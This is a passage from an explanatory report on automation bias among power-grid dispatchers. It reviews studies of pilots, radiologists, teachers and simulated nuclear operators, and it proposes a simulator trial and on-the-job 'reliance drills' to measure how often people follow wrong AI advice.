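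The middle row of the table is the most informative about expertise, because those participants had relevant training and still showed the bias. In one task, people such as medical students labelled medical articles by topic. But this work wasn't part of their job, so they may have shown the bias because they lacked either practice at the task or a reason to do it well.

Even in the bottom row, three of the seven studies found some bias. The four that didn't may have been too small to detect it, since experts are harder to recruit than crowd workers. Counting studies also doesn't measure how many wrong recommendations the experts followed.

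Comparisons within a single study avoid some of these problems. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which radiologists all did the same kind of task, reading mammograms with an AI that sometimes gave wrong advice. The wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy at every level of experience, but less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow it.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that more than 1,300 teachers were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they thought an AI, rather than a person, had given it. According to PsyPost, they were working teachers in Greece and the study was preregistered. Teachers are experts at grading, so familiarity with a task doesn't stop people from deferring to a machine. Because the experiment didn't vary expertise, it can't show whether lay people would have deferred more. The result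 also may not apply fully to dispatchers, since leaving a grade alone takes less effort than carrying out a switching action.

### Pilots who made the error anyway

Pilots are perhaps the best comparison with dispatchers, because they too have long training, written procedures, and instruments that can contradict the automation. They also have far more at stake in their real work than a crowd worker does. In the 1992 study described earlier, three-quarters of the pilots still shut down the wrong engine on the advice of an automated checklist. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes another simulator test in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire message, although they could have checked five other indicators.

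The fire message was a false reading, but it resembles a false recommendation more than the frozen meter does, because the other indicators were still correct and the pilots could have used them to find out that there was no fire. The message was also frightening, and ignoring a real engine fire could be fatal, so some pilots may have judged that shutting down a healthy engine was the safer mistake. A dispatcher could not justify the western switch this way, because it overloads one line to relieve another, but might reason similarly about advice to cut off some customers to prevent a blackout.

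In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits to test one of the survey's suggested explanations, that people make these errors because they have too little reason to check. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this link only when they looked back through the results, and it may exist only because careful people also feel more responsible. Knowing that they will have to answer for a blackout may help dispatchers if they feel that responsibility, but a rule that makes them formally responsible for the tool's mistakes might do little.

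Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An operator who followed a wrong recommendation might therefore sincerely report that the evidence supported it. Researchers who want to know whether dispatchers checked the advice would need a record of what was on their screens.

Later experiments with students and professional pilots found automation bias in crews as well as in people working alone, even when they had been explicitly trained to verify the automation. Crew 4 at Halden shows one way this can happen. Two of its members had the right suspicion, but the supervisor didn't act on it. A second dispatcher would help only if they checked the evidence independently and the person in charge listened.

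These pilot experiments are more than two decades old, and the pilots used checklists and warning systems, not machine-learning tools. Newer evidence is scarce. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe research on automation bias in modern AI-driven workplaces as still limited. Twenty-one commercial pilots tried an AI assistant in autumn 2025, according to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*. One aim was to learn how much information pilots need about the AI, but that doesn't measure whether they catch its mistakes.

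Experience may also have opposite effects on the two kinds of error. Jovchevski and colleagues report that experienced pilots in the 1998 study were more prone to omission errors (missed problems) than inexperienced ones. Among the radiologists, the more experienced were less likely to follow wrong advice. The professions and tasks are too different for a firm conclusion, but a veteran dispatcher might reject the western switch at a glance and still overlook an overload on line B because no alert had appeared.

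## Do time pressure and workload make operators lean on advice?

A dispatcher may have to judge a recommendation while a line is overloaded and other alarms are waiting. Dispatchers might then accept more advice because they have no time to check it, which would tend to raise the over-reliance rate. They might also stop using the tool because reading its advice takes time they could spend acting, and that would raise the under-reliance rate.

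Time pressure depends on how much time is available compared with how much the job needs, while workload is the mental demand of the job. A dispatcher who has to press one obvious switch within a minute is under time pressure but has little to think about, while one comparing 20 plans for tomorrow may have a high workload and hours to spare. The two usually rise together in an emergency, so an experiment has to vary them separately to show which one changes behaviour.

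### A time budget for one overload

Suppose that in the invented storm, line B can carry its overload for six minutes before it trips. Testing an action in the study tool takes three minutes, as in the earlier example. Understanding the recommendation takes two minutes, and so does carrying out a switching action. A dispatcher who knows this kind of overload can think of a solution in one minute. One who has never seen it spends six minutes testing two switching actions that don't work before trying a third. All these times are illustrative.

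| What the dispatcher does | Find or understand an action | Test it | Carry it out | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the recommendation after testing it | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Follows the recommendation untested | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Tests and uses a familiar solution | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Searches for a new solution by hand | 6 | 3 | 2 | 11 |

With 15 minutes available, the dispatcher could do any of these. With six minutes, their options depend on whether they know the problem. If they don't, they have time only to follow the recommendation untested. If they do, they have just enough time to test and use their own solution but not to test the recommendation, so they will probably ignore the tool. The same deadline and advice can therefore produce opposite reactions that are both sensible.

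Clearer advice could also lead to more checking, because it leaves the dispatcher more of the six minutes for a test. If the dispatcher has to look up equipment numbers, as ACAT's user did, understanding the recommendation might take five minutes, and following it would take seven in total, even without a test. If understanding it takes only half a minute, the dispatcher can test it and carry it out in a total of five and a half minutes.

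Workload reduces this budget when other tasks use up minutes. A phone call that takes two of the six minutes leaves too little time to test either the recommendation or a familiar solution. Even when there is time to spare, a dispatcher distracted by other work could run the test without taking in the result, as some students in the space-capsule experiment seem to have checked their readings without taking them in.

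### Forecasts improve as time runs out

How much time dispatchers have depends on how far ahead they are working. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, listened to senior and regional operators think aloud during two sessions in TenneT's control room. The operators' decisions depended strongly on the time available and how predictable the grid was. A day ahead, they have plenty of time, but forecasts may differ on where the overloads will be. In real time, they know what the problem is but have to solve it quickly. Planning for later the same day falls in between.

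Koster and colleagues designed a way of working with an AI tool for each of these situations. In their real-time scenario, a piece of equipment fails, and the operator looks at plans the software prepared in advance, then asks for a new calculation that accounts for a further loss. To get an answer quickly, the operator limits the calculation to one region and less than five minutes, then chooses one of the resulting plans. In the day-ahead scenario, the operator sees four forecasts, asks for plans for two of them, and has the AI test each plan against the other forecast. The operator may then hold off and watch how well the plan works as the forecasts change.

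The five-minute limit comes from a design scenario and isn't a measured deadline, but a calculation that long would take too much time in the storm example. The dispatcher has six minutes and would need four of them to understand the result and switch the lines. The plans prepared in advance would then be the only advice they could use.

Running a test in the study tool in real time is more informative than running one on a forecast, but a dispatcher may not have time to do it. Time pressure could therefore explain why a dispatcher follows a bad recommendation during an emergency, but it is a poor explanation for following a bad plan for the next day.

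Koster and colleagues proposed designs but didn't measure reliance. The workload results from other grid tools are ACAT's mixed readings from one engineer and a score of zero from three GridOptions users. Those tests didn't compare short and long deadlines either.

### Workload in a simulated nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has published experiments that varied the demands on people working with automation. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*, describe two of them. (The year comes from the number of the report series, and this volume cites research from as late as 2024.)

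The participants were students who had never operated a nuclear plant. Each played a reactor operator in a crew of three, with researchers in the other two roles, and worked through a simplified emergency procedure for a loss of alternating-current power. They checked the state of equipment, watched instruments for changes and operated controls, all while monitoring 12 gauges. A computerised procedure gave its own evaluation at each step. These evaluations were right about 90% of the time, and the students knew the procedure was highly reliable but not perfect.

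In the experiment with 45 students, Watkins and colleagues compared two levels of automation. At the lower level, the student had to approve or override each evaluation. At the higher level, the software went ahead unless the student objected within a set time. The higher level cut the average response time from 8.8 seconds to 7.3, but students' ratings of time pressure on the NASA Task Load Index rose from 19 to 28 out of 100. The index's overall score didn't change significantly, though heartbeat recordings and a simpler rating of workload during the tasks suggested that the higher level was more demanding. Trust was about the same at both levels.

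Watkins and colleagues suggest that the students felt hurried because they had to keep track of how long they had to object. A grid tool that switched lines unless the dispatcher stopped it would create a similar deadline, and a dispatcher who ran out of time would accept the advice by default. Two of the 25 evaluations in each run were wrong, but the experiment doesn't show how often people would let wrong advice through this way because the researchers measured performance only by reaction time.

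The experiment with 31 students varied the workload while keeping automation at the lower level. The software drew a box around the exact control the student needed in the easier version, and around a group of controls in the harder one. Ratings of mental demand rose from 24 to 31 out of 100 in the harder version, while ratings of time pressure stayed at about 13. This separates workload from time pressure better than most studies do, although the change in workload was small and the overall score stayed at about 17.

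This experiment added 20 steps in which the software proposed a rate for changing the plant's power, and the student had to reject any rate above 50 MW a minute. Six of the 45 evaluations in each run were wrong. Watkins and colleagues report an automation dependence score, which they define as the share of steps in which the student followed the automation, but their formulas measure something different.

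| Task (29 students) | Score, low workload | Score, high workload | What the formula counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking equipment | 96% | 93% | All correct responses, including rejections of wrong advice |
| Changing power | 98% | 96% | All correct responses, including rejections of wrong advice |
| Watching an instrument | 41% | 52% | Correct responses given through the procedure screen |
| Operating a control | 78% | 70% | Correct responses given through the procedure screen |

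Workload had a significant effect only on the steps for watching an instrument, where the score rose from 41% to 52%. This is weak evidence that busier people lean on advice, because each student had only four of these steps per run and the difference is about 0.4 of a step. The rise suggests that students generally used the automation more, relying more on the procedure screen and less on the manual controls. The score excludes wrong responses, so it doesn't show that they followed more wrong advice.

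For checking equipment and changing power, the "dependence" score is the same as accuracy. A student who followed all 17 evaluations in the checking steps, including the two wrong ones, would score 88%, while one who rejected only the two wrong ones would score 100%.

These scores do put an upper limit on the over-reliance rate. At low workload, students made an average of 0.72 errors in the 17 checking steps. If every error had come from following a wrong evaluation, they would have followed 36% of the wrong evaluations. The same calculation gives 59% at high workload. The real rates may be much lower, because students could also make errors by rejecting correct evaluations. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two versions, so the difference between these limits isn't evidence that workload increased over-reliance.

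Even the harder version was not very demanding, and Watkins and colleagues were more concerned about boredom than overload. The students noticed only 58% of the changes on the gauges they were supposed to watch alongside the main task. Trust ratings didn't differ between the two workloads and correlated only weakly with the dependence scores. The experiment provides little evidence about a dispatcher handling several urgent alarms.

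### Aviators with four tasks at once

A US Army experiment kept its participants busier. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested 17 active-duty aviators with an average of about 2,200 flight hours. The aviators had to monitor systems, handle communications, track a target and manage resources at the same time on a computer. They could hand any task to the automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance fell below a threshold. Each aviator did four five-minute trials, two with automation that was 70% reliable and two with automation that was 90% reliable.

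The aviators used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability. Their use depended more on the type of task. Without a prompt, they turned on the automation for resource management in 59 of 68 trials and for tracking in 51, but for communications in only 25 and for system monitoring in 24. Using automation for an extra 10% of the time was associated with a task score about one point higher, but not with a lower workload. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation, so the work felt no easier.

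Using the less reliable automation as much as the more reliable kind wasn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who can't keep up with four tasks may do better to hand one to mediocre automation than to neglect that task. A dispatcher could reason the same way about routine alarms, though a wrong switching action would usually do more harm than a missed target in a computer exercise.

The aviators were more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high. Their average workload rating was 20.8 when they accepted a prompt and 15.9 when they didn't. This supports the idea that busy operators accept more help, but it is only a correlation, since a difficult moment could have both raised an aviator's workload and made the automation more useful.

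Changing the pattern of task load had no significant effect on how much the aviators used the automation. This was a weak test of workload, because both patterns alternated between easier and harder periods. Ranes and colleagues also didn't vary the time allowed for each decision, so their experiment can't separate the effect of a deadline from that of having four tasks.

Accepting a prompt meant switching the automation on, so the study measured general use of automation. It doesn't show how often participants followed wrong advice.

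### Trust and self-confidence

Ranes and colleagues measured each aviator's general tendency to trust automation before the trials and their trust in this system after each trial. Neither was significantly related to how much the aviators used the system. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but larger collections of evidence also suggest that any relationship is weak. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviewed published experiments and found an average correlation of 0.15 between trust and dependence on automation, which means trust would account for only about 2% of the variation in dependence.

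Patton also looked for studies that varied workload and measured both trust and behaviour. Only three were usable, and their results were mixed. In one, busier people agreed more with the automation's alerts but less with its signals that all was well. In the other two, people spent less time looking at the automated task when busier, although their trust stayed the same in one and fell in the other. People can therefore check a machine less without trusting it more. Less checking could make dispatchers more likely to commit omission errors, and a trust questionnaire would not detect the change.

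In Patton's own experiments, people managed a simulated warehouse or looked for hostile ships, and could choose whether to use automation. They used it more when they had high trust in it and low confidence in themselves. Making the warehouse task harder didn't change how much they used the automation, but it didn't change their self-confidence either. In the ship task, automation use differed between the easiest and hardest of four difficulty levels, which suggests that people react to difficulty only when it changes a lot. In the last experiment, how demanding people found the task influenced their use of automation.

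These results concern general use of automation, not wrong advice, but they fit the storm example, in which a dispatcher with a familiar solution ignores the tool and a dispatcher without one accepts its recommendation. A heavy workload might therefore have little effect on experts when they are confident of their own answer, but a much larger effect when the problem is unfamiliar.

### Experiments with shorter deadlines

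Security analysts are a useful comparison with dispatchers because they often have to sort through many alerts quickly. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, had participants sort simulated alerts with an AI tool that was sometimes misleading. The participants were familiar with technical systems, but not all were professional analysts. Some accepted more recommendations and decided faster as the session went on. Others, who met errors early, kept checking and overriding the tool even when it was right.

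Malamas and Koutras don't report a separate rate for following wrong recommendations, and their description of the participants omits the number. They state that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it's unclear why only some people met early errors. They didn't vary the time available, so the study can't show that time pressure made anyone accept more advice. The participants who decided faster may have done so because they had stopped checking.

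Researchers in pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples, did vary time pressure. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), 28 medical experts made numerical estimates with and without AI advice, and with and without time pressure. The advice significantly improved their accuracy, while time pressure had no significant effect on it. But when the experts adopted wrong advice, they followed it more closely under time pressure, and their average error was 27.8 instead of 19.4.

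*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a newer pathology study, found clear cases of automation bias about 7% of the time. (This isn't comparable with the 43% in the space-capsule experiment, which is the share of students who followed a single wrong diagnosis.) Time pressure didn't make clear cases of automation bias more frequent, but it did increase participants' reliance on the AI and seemed to make the resulting errors more severe. Time pressure also reduced performance when participants worked alone, and the AI's advice appeared to offset some of that decline.

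The two pathology studies, which both measured responses to wrong advice, partly support the claim that pressure leads to over-reliance. Experts under time pressure gave the AI's advice more weight, which is reasonable if the advice is usually good, but they didn't follow wrong advice more often. Whether pressure would also make dispatchers give advice more weight depends on whether a grid decision allows partial reliance. A pathologist can move an estimate halfway towards the AI's figure, but a dispatcher advised to open a switch can only open it or leave it closed.

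Time pressure may also make people less attached to their own first answer. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) examined whether pathology experts followed AI advice more closely when it was near their initial estimate. Time pressure weakened this tendency and increased their dependence on the advice. A dispatcher in a hurry might likewise be more willing to accept a recommendation that contradicts their first idea, whether or not that idea is right. The three pathology papers use similar tasks and measures and may share participants, so their findings may not be independent.

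The pathology task was also unlikely to make anyone stop using the tool, because the AI's advice was a number that an expert could read at a glance, and ignoring it would have saved almost no time. A dispatcher, by contrast, has to work out which equipment a recommendation refers to and how the action would affect the rest of the grid. In the chemical-plant experiment by Amazu and colleagues, where participants had to divide their attention between the AI's suggestions and written procedures, some turned to the AI when time ran short and others gave up on it.

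## What a simulator trial must include to settle the question

The three views predict different results, so a trial on dispatchers could decide between them. If dispatchers tend to follow wrong advice, they will choose a bad action much more often when the tool recommends it than when they work alone. If they tend to ignore good advice, correct recommendations will hardly improve their results, even on problems they often get wrong without help. If the form of the advice matters most, both errors will become less common when the same calculations appear in a different format. More than one view could be right.

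### Who takes part and what they see

The participants should be serving dispatchers working on a model of their own grid. Students can't show whether years of experience help someone spot bad advice. *Novices as Models of Expert Operators* argues, from three studies at the US nuclear regulator's test facility, that students can stand in for professionals, but its argument concerns how the two groups respond to workload. An unfamiliar grid creates a similar problem. After testing ACAT with an expert who had never seen the test grid, Wenskovitch and colleagues concluded that future participants would need more training with both the grid and the tool.

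One workable plan would use 36 dispatchers, 12 from each of three utilities. Recruiting them would be difficult, but *Criteria for safety-related nuclear-power-plant operator actions* reports ten simulator exercises with 24 groups of operators from three utilities. Each utility would prepare 12 events on its own grid model and write one correct and one wrong recommendation for each event. Every dispatcher would see each of their utility's events once.

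| Dispatchers | Events 1–4 | Events 5–8 | Events 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (4 from each utility) | Wrong advice | Correct advice | No advice |
| Group B (4 from each utility) | Correct advice | No advice | Wrong advice |
| Group C (4 from each utility) | No advice | Wrong advice | Correct advice |

This makes correct and wrong advice equal in difficulty, because each event appears equally often with both. Expert ratings of difficulty would be a poor substitute. Without the tool, the ACAT participant took 417 seconds on a scenario that experts had rated easy and 289 seconds on one they had rated medium, although he was seeing both for the second time. Difficulty may also affect how people react to a mistake. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) tested the prediction that errors on easy tasks put people off a tool more than errors on hard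 ones.

In each block of four events with advice, a dispatcher would face every combination of two formats and two deadlines. One format would be a single recommendation, and the other a table of plans like the one in GridOptions, with the recommended plan at the top. Both formats would have to use the same calculations and come with the same study tool, because otherwise the trial would compare amounts of information instead of formats.

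Even the short deadline should leave dispatchers time to test a recommendation, which took seven minutes in the storm example. Otherwise, following it untested would be weak evidence of automation bias. Deadlines of eight and 15 minutes would allow enough time and still put dispatchers under different amounts of pressure.

The experimenters would script the recommendations so that they knew which were wrong. This is common practice; seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated AI. The scripted mistakes should come from the failures of a real tool, because invented mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

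Comparing runs with and without advice shows how much the advice changed dispatchers' decisions. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a way to calculate this when nobody has recorded what each person would have chosen before seeing the advice. Suppose unaided dispatchers choose the bad action in 10% of runs, and dispatchers whose tool recommends it choose it in 46%. The advice could have changed the decision in 90% of runs and did so in 36% of all runs, which gives an acceptance rate of 40%. The paper calculates this rate for each case, sets negative values to zero and then averages. With only a few dispatchers per event, that would inflate the result, because setting negative values to zero removes chance decreases that would otherwise offset chance increases. Calculating the rate from the pooled runs avoids this problem.

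### Deciding in advance which answers are right

Wenskovitch and colleagues called establishing the right answer a major challenge because a grid problem can have several good solutions. A trial of wrong advice can use their system and action penalties, but the experimenters must also classify the recommendations before the first run.

The experimenters could first run a full power-flow calculation, including the next contingency, for every plausible action in an event. An action is unsafe if it leaves or causes a violation, or breaks a written procedure. It is good if it is safe and costs little more than the cheapest safe option. In the storm example, the western switch is unsafe and the northern switch is good. Shifting generation is safe but expensive, so they shouldn't use it as either the correct or the wrong recommendation. A panel of dispatchers who aren't taking part could then classify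 the same actions without knowing the experimenters' verdicts, and the experimenters would drop any event on which the panel disagreed.

The same classification would apply to the dispatcher's final action, including any safe action chosen in place of good advice. Under a short deadline, an expensive solution that a dispatcher finds quickly may deserve to count as good, but the experimenters would have to decide this beforehand.

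Investigators also have to choose how bad the wrong advice should be. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, advise that planted mistakes should be significant but not too obvious, and that investigators with no clear threshold should vary the severity. A grid trial could include some actions that overload a line by 4% and others by 20%. In every case, the dispatcher must have a way to discover the problem, such as running the study tool or checking the list of outages. This requirement rules out faults like the frozen meter.

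### Keeping dispatchers from learning the answers

The ACAT experiment shows why each dispatcher should see an event only once. Wenskovitch and colleagues assumed that a training session would limit the effects of learning. But when the participant repeated three scenarios without ACAT, all three times fell by more than half, in one case from 591 seconds to 194. (The researchers found no correlation between the order of the trials and the penalty scores, so the learning affected speed more clearly than quality.)

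A long gap before repeating a scenario is another option. In the breast-cancer screening study *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) waited nine months before showing radiologists the same images again, and the radiologists didn't report remembering them. But a grid emergency that someone spent ten minutes solving is probably more memorable than one mammogram among thousands.

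Dispatchers at the same utility also talk to each other. If one mentions that the tool's advice would have overloaded a line, the next participant will arrive suspicious. The experimenters can ask participants not to discuss the trial, and can check whether people tested late reject more advice than those tested early.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose each of the eight operators who tested GridOptions had received one wrong recommendation and all eight had rejected it. This would look reassuring, but eight trials can't rule out a serious problem. When nobody makes an error in n independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from zero to

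Upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

If dispatchers make no errors in eight trials, the upper limit on the share of wrong recommendations they follow is about 37%. At that rate, eight trials without an error would still happen about once in 40 attempts. With 60 independent trials and no errors, the upper limit falls to about 6%.

Giving each operator more wrong recommendations helps less than it seems to. Ten trials from each of eight operators make 80, but a careful operator will tend to be careful in all ten. Statisticians describe this similarity with a correlation, which is 0 if trials from the same person are no more alike than trials from different people, and 1 if each person always does the same thing. The number of independent trials that would give the same precision is

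Effective number = total trials ÷ [1 + (trials per operator − 1) × correlation]

With a correlation of 0.3, the 80 trials count as about 22 independent trials (80 ÷ 3.7). If none of them produced an error, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 16%, whereas an analyst who treated all 80 as independent would report 4.5%. More trials with the same people wouldn't solve this, because eight operators can never count as more than about 27 independent trials (8 ÷ 0.3). The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and the study would have to estimate the real value.

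In the plan with 36 dispatchers, each person gets four wrong recommendations, for a total of 144, which count as about 76 independent trials. If dispatchers followed 43% of the wrong advice, as the students in the space-capsule experiment did, the interval would run from about 32% to 54%. If they followed none of it, the upper limit would be about 5%. The true uncertainty would be somewhat larger because events also differ, and nearly everyone who received an unusually tempting recommendation could follow it.

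Correlation is less of a problem when comparing formats, because each dispatcher uses both and serves as their own comparison. Suppose the table of plans reduces the over-reliance rate from 40% to 20%. An 80% chance of detecting this requires about 82 wrong recommendations per format if all responses are independent, or about 57 if every dispatcher uses both formats and the correlation is 0.3. The proposed trial provides 72. Detecting a drop from 40% to 30% in the same design would require about 250 per format, so the trial could easily miss an improvement that a utility would care about.

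### How often the advice should be wrong

A tool good enough for a control room would seldom be wrong, so a trial with a realistic error rate would be very long. The figures below assume ten minutes per run.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Runs needed for 30 wrong-advice trials | Simulator hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,500 | 250 |
| 10% | 300 | 50 |
| 20% | 150 | 25 |
| 50% | 60 | 10 |

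If 2% of recommendations were wrong, it would take 1,200 hours to present the plan's 144 wrong ones, or about 33 hours for each of the 36 dispatchers. Few utilities could spare that many dispatchers for most of a working week.

Making errors more common saves time but leads dispatchers to expect them. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people caught more of a machine's failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. The uncrewed-vehicle experiment described earlier, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), tested 193 students and members of the public. Participants with the more transparent display followed 24% of the wrong recommendations from a tool that was 65% reliable and 35% from one that was 90% reliable. With the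 less transparent display, reliability made no significant difference.

The breast-cancer study found a larger effect among professionals. Evans and colleagues slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, which raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 images in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed only 12%. They also raised more false alarms there (27% against 20%), although that difference wasn't significant. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern in a labelling task, with fewer misses and more false alarms as targets became more common.

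These people were looking for rare targets, not judging recommendations as a dispatcher does, but bad recommendations would also be rare. A trial in which half the advice is wrong could therefore make over-reliance look lower than it is and under-reliance look higher.

A reasonable compromise is to make 10% of the advice wrong. Each dispatcher would receive 40 recommendations: four wrong ones, the four matched correct ones, and 32 correct ones on additional events. With the four unaided runs, this would take about seven hours and 20 minutes, spread over two days. The first wrong recommendation should come only after a long series of correct ones, and the experimenters shouldn't reveal any mistakes until the end.

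Researchers should also analyze separately the first wrong recommendation each dispatcher receives, because nothing in the trial has yet made them suspicious. This would give 36 responses, one per dispatcher, so repeated answers from the same person would not reduce the effective sample size. If none were errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be just under 10%. If dispatchers followed many of the first wrong recommendations but few of the later ones, the trial itself would probably have made them wary.

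### What a simulator leaves out

Nobody loses power when a dispatcher makes a mistake in a simulator, and this could affect the results in either direction. Some dispatchers may accept advice casually because nothing is at stake, while others may check everything because they expect a trap. A bonus for good decisions might make the first group more careful, but it could make the second group behave even less like they normally do.

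Recording the sessions could have a similar effect. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports that people missed fewer targets when a camera was filming them, though the effect was small and barely significant (p = 0.047). A trial still needs recordings to establish what dispatchers checked.

There is little evidence on whether simulator behaviour carries over to real control rooms. *Response times of nuclear power plant operations* (Beare, Dorris and Kozinsky, 1982) compared how long experienced nuclear operators took to make their first correct response in simulators and in real events. They were generally faster in the simulator, and their times varied less. The comparison was preliminary, is more than 40 years old and doesn't involve machine advice. The radiologists also did better in the laboratory than at work, though the frequency of cancer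 differed between the two. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), research on how people oversee AI in real work is only beginning.

The limited evidence suggests that simulators make operators look more alert than they are. A utility should therefore take it seriously if dispatchers follow many wrong recommendations in a simulator, but even if they follow very few, they might follow more on an ordinary night shift.

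Ordinary shifts also include long uneventful periods. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites studies showing that people can't sustain attention efficiently for hours. A ten-minute run that opens with an overload doesn't test sustained attention. Experimenters could run a full eight-hour shift with a single emergency near the end, but 30 wrong recommendations would then take 240 hours, almost as long as the trial with 2% wrong advice.

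Two days in a simulator also can't reproduce months of experience with a tool that is nearly always right. A utility could get closer by testing dispatchers after they had used the tool at work for six months. The dispatchers would already know what to expect from the tool, so the experimenters would need fewer correct recommendations to establish that it was reliable. This only works for a tool already in service, so the trial would come too late to help the utility decide whether to introduce it.

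### Planting errors in normal work

Hunter and colleagues propose testing people on the job with "reliance drills", in which an organisation secretly adds a mistake to an AI tool's output and sees whether the user notices. They compare this to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. In their medical example, an AI assistant drafts doctors' replies to patients, and about one draft in 1,000 contains a deliberate medical error. The software blocks the doctor from sending any email during the drill and shows a warning if the doctor tries to send the faulty draft.

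Drills would avoid several of the simulator's problems, because dispatchers would be doing real work on a normal shift with a tool they had used for months. Drills could also keep errors rare. But Hunter and colleagues proposed the method without testing it. They outline an experiment in which at least about 150 medical students would answer exam questions without AI, with AI, or with AI that gave one or two deliberately wrong answers followed by feedback. The experiment would show whether drills reduce over-reliance and whether they also make people reject good advice.

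The breast-cancer study is a partial precedent, since Evans and colleagues planted test cases in real clinical work and suggested that hospitals could use the method for audits. The radiologists had agreed in advance to take part, yet none reported recognising a planted case, so utilities could probably tell dispatchers that drills would happen without revealing when. But the method is riskier in a control room, because a planted recommendation about a real overload takes up time that the dispatcher needs to fix it, whereas a planted mammogram belongs to no current patient, so mistakes about it harm nobody.

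Hunter and colleagues urge more caution where decisions are urgent, open-ended or irreversible, or where few safeguards exist. Clearing an overload in real time meets most of these conditions. Hunter and colleagues would allow drills for nuclear command and control only in a separate training environment, and drills for real-time grid control probably belong there too. Day-ahead planning is better suited to drills during real work. The software could insert a bad plan in the evening, record whether the dispatcher approved it, then block it and display the correct one, hours before anyone had to switch a line. Managers could avoid scheduling drills on stormy days, and dispatchers could have the right to suspend them.

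Drills would produce results slowly. If a control room received 40 recommendations a day and one in 1,000 was planted as a drill, dispatchers would see one every 25 days, and collecting 60 would take about four years. Ten control rooms pooling their results could collect 60 in five months.

Drills could also change the behaviour they measure. Hunter and colleagues warn that staff may become anxious about being tricked, reject too much good advice, or turn to AI tools their employer doesn't monitor. They recommend explaining the purpose after each drill and starting with a simple warning for people who fail. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a similar overcorrection in an attempt to help people find rare targets. After short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, people found more of the rare ones but also raised more false alarms. A utility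 that ran drills would therefore need to track how often dispatchers rejected good plans as well as how often they approved the planted bad ones.
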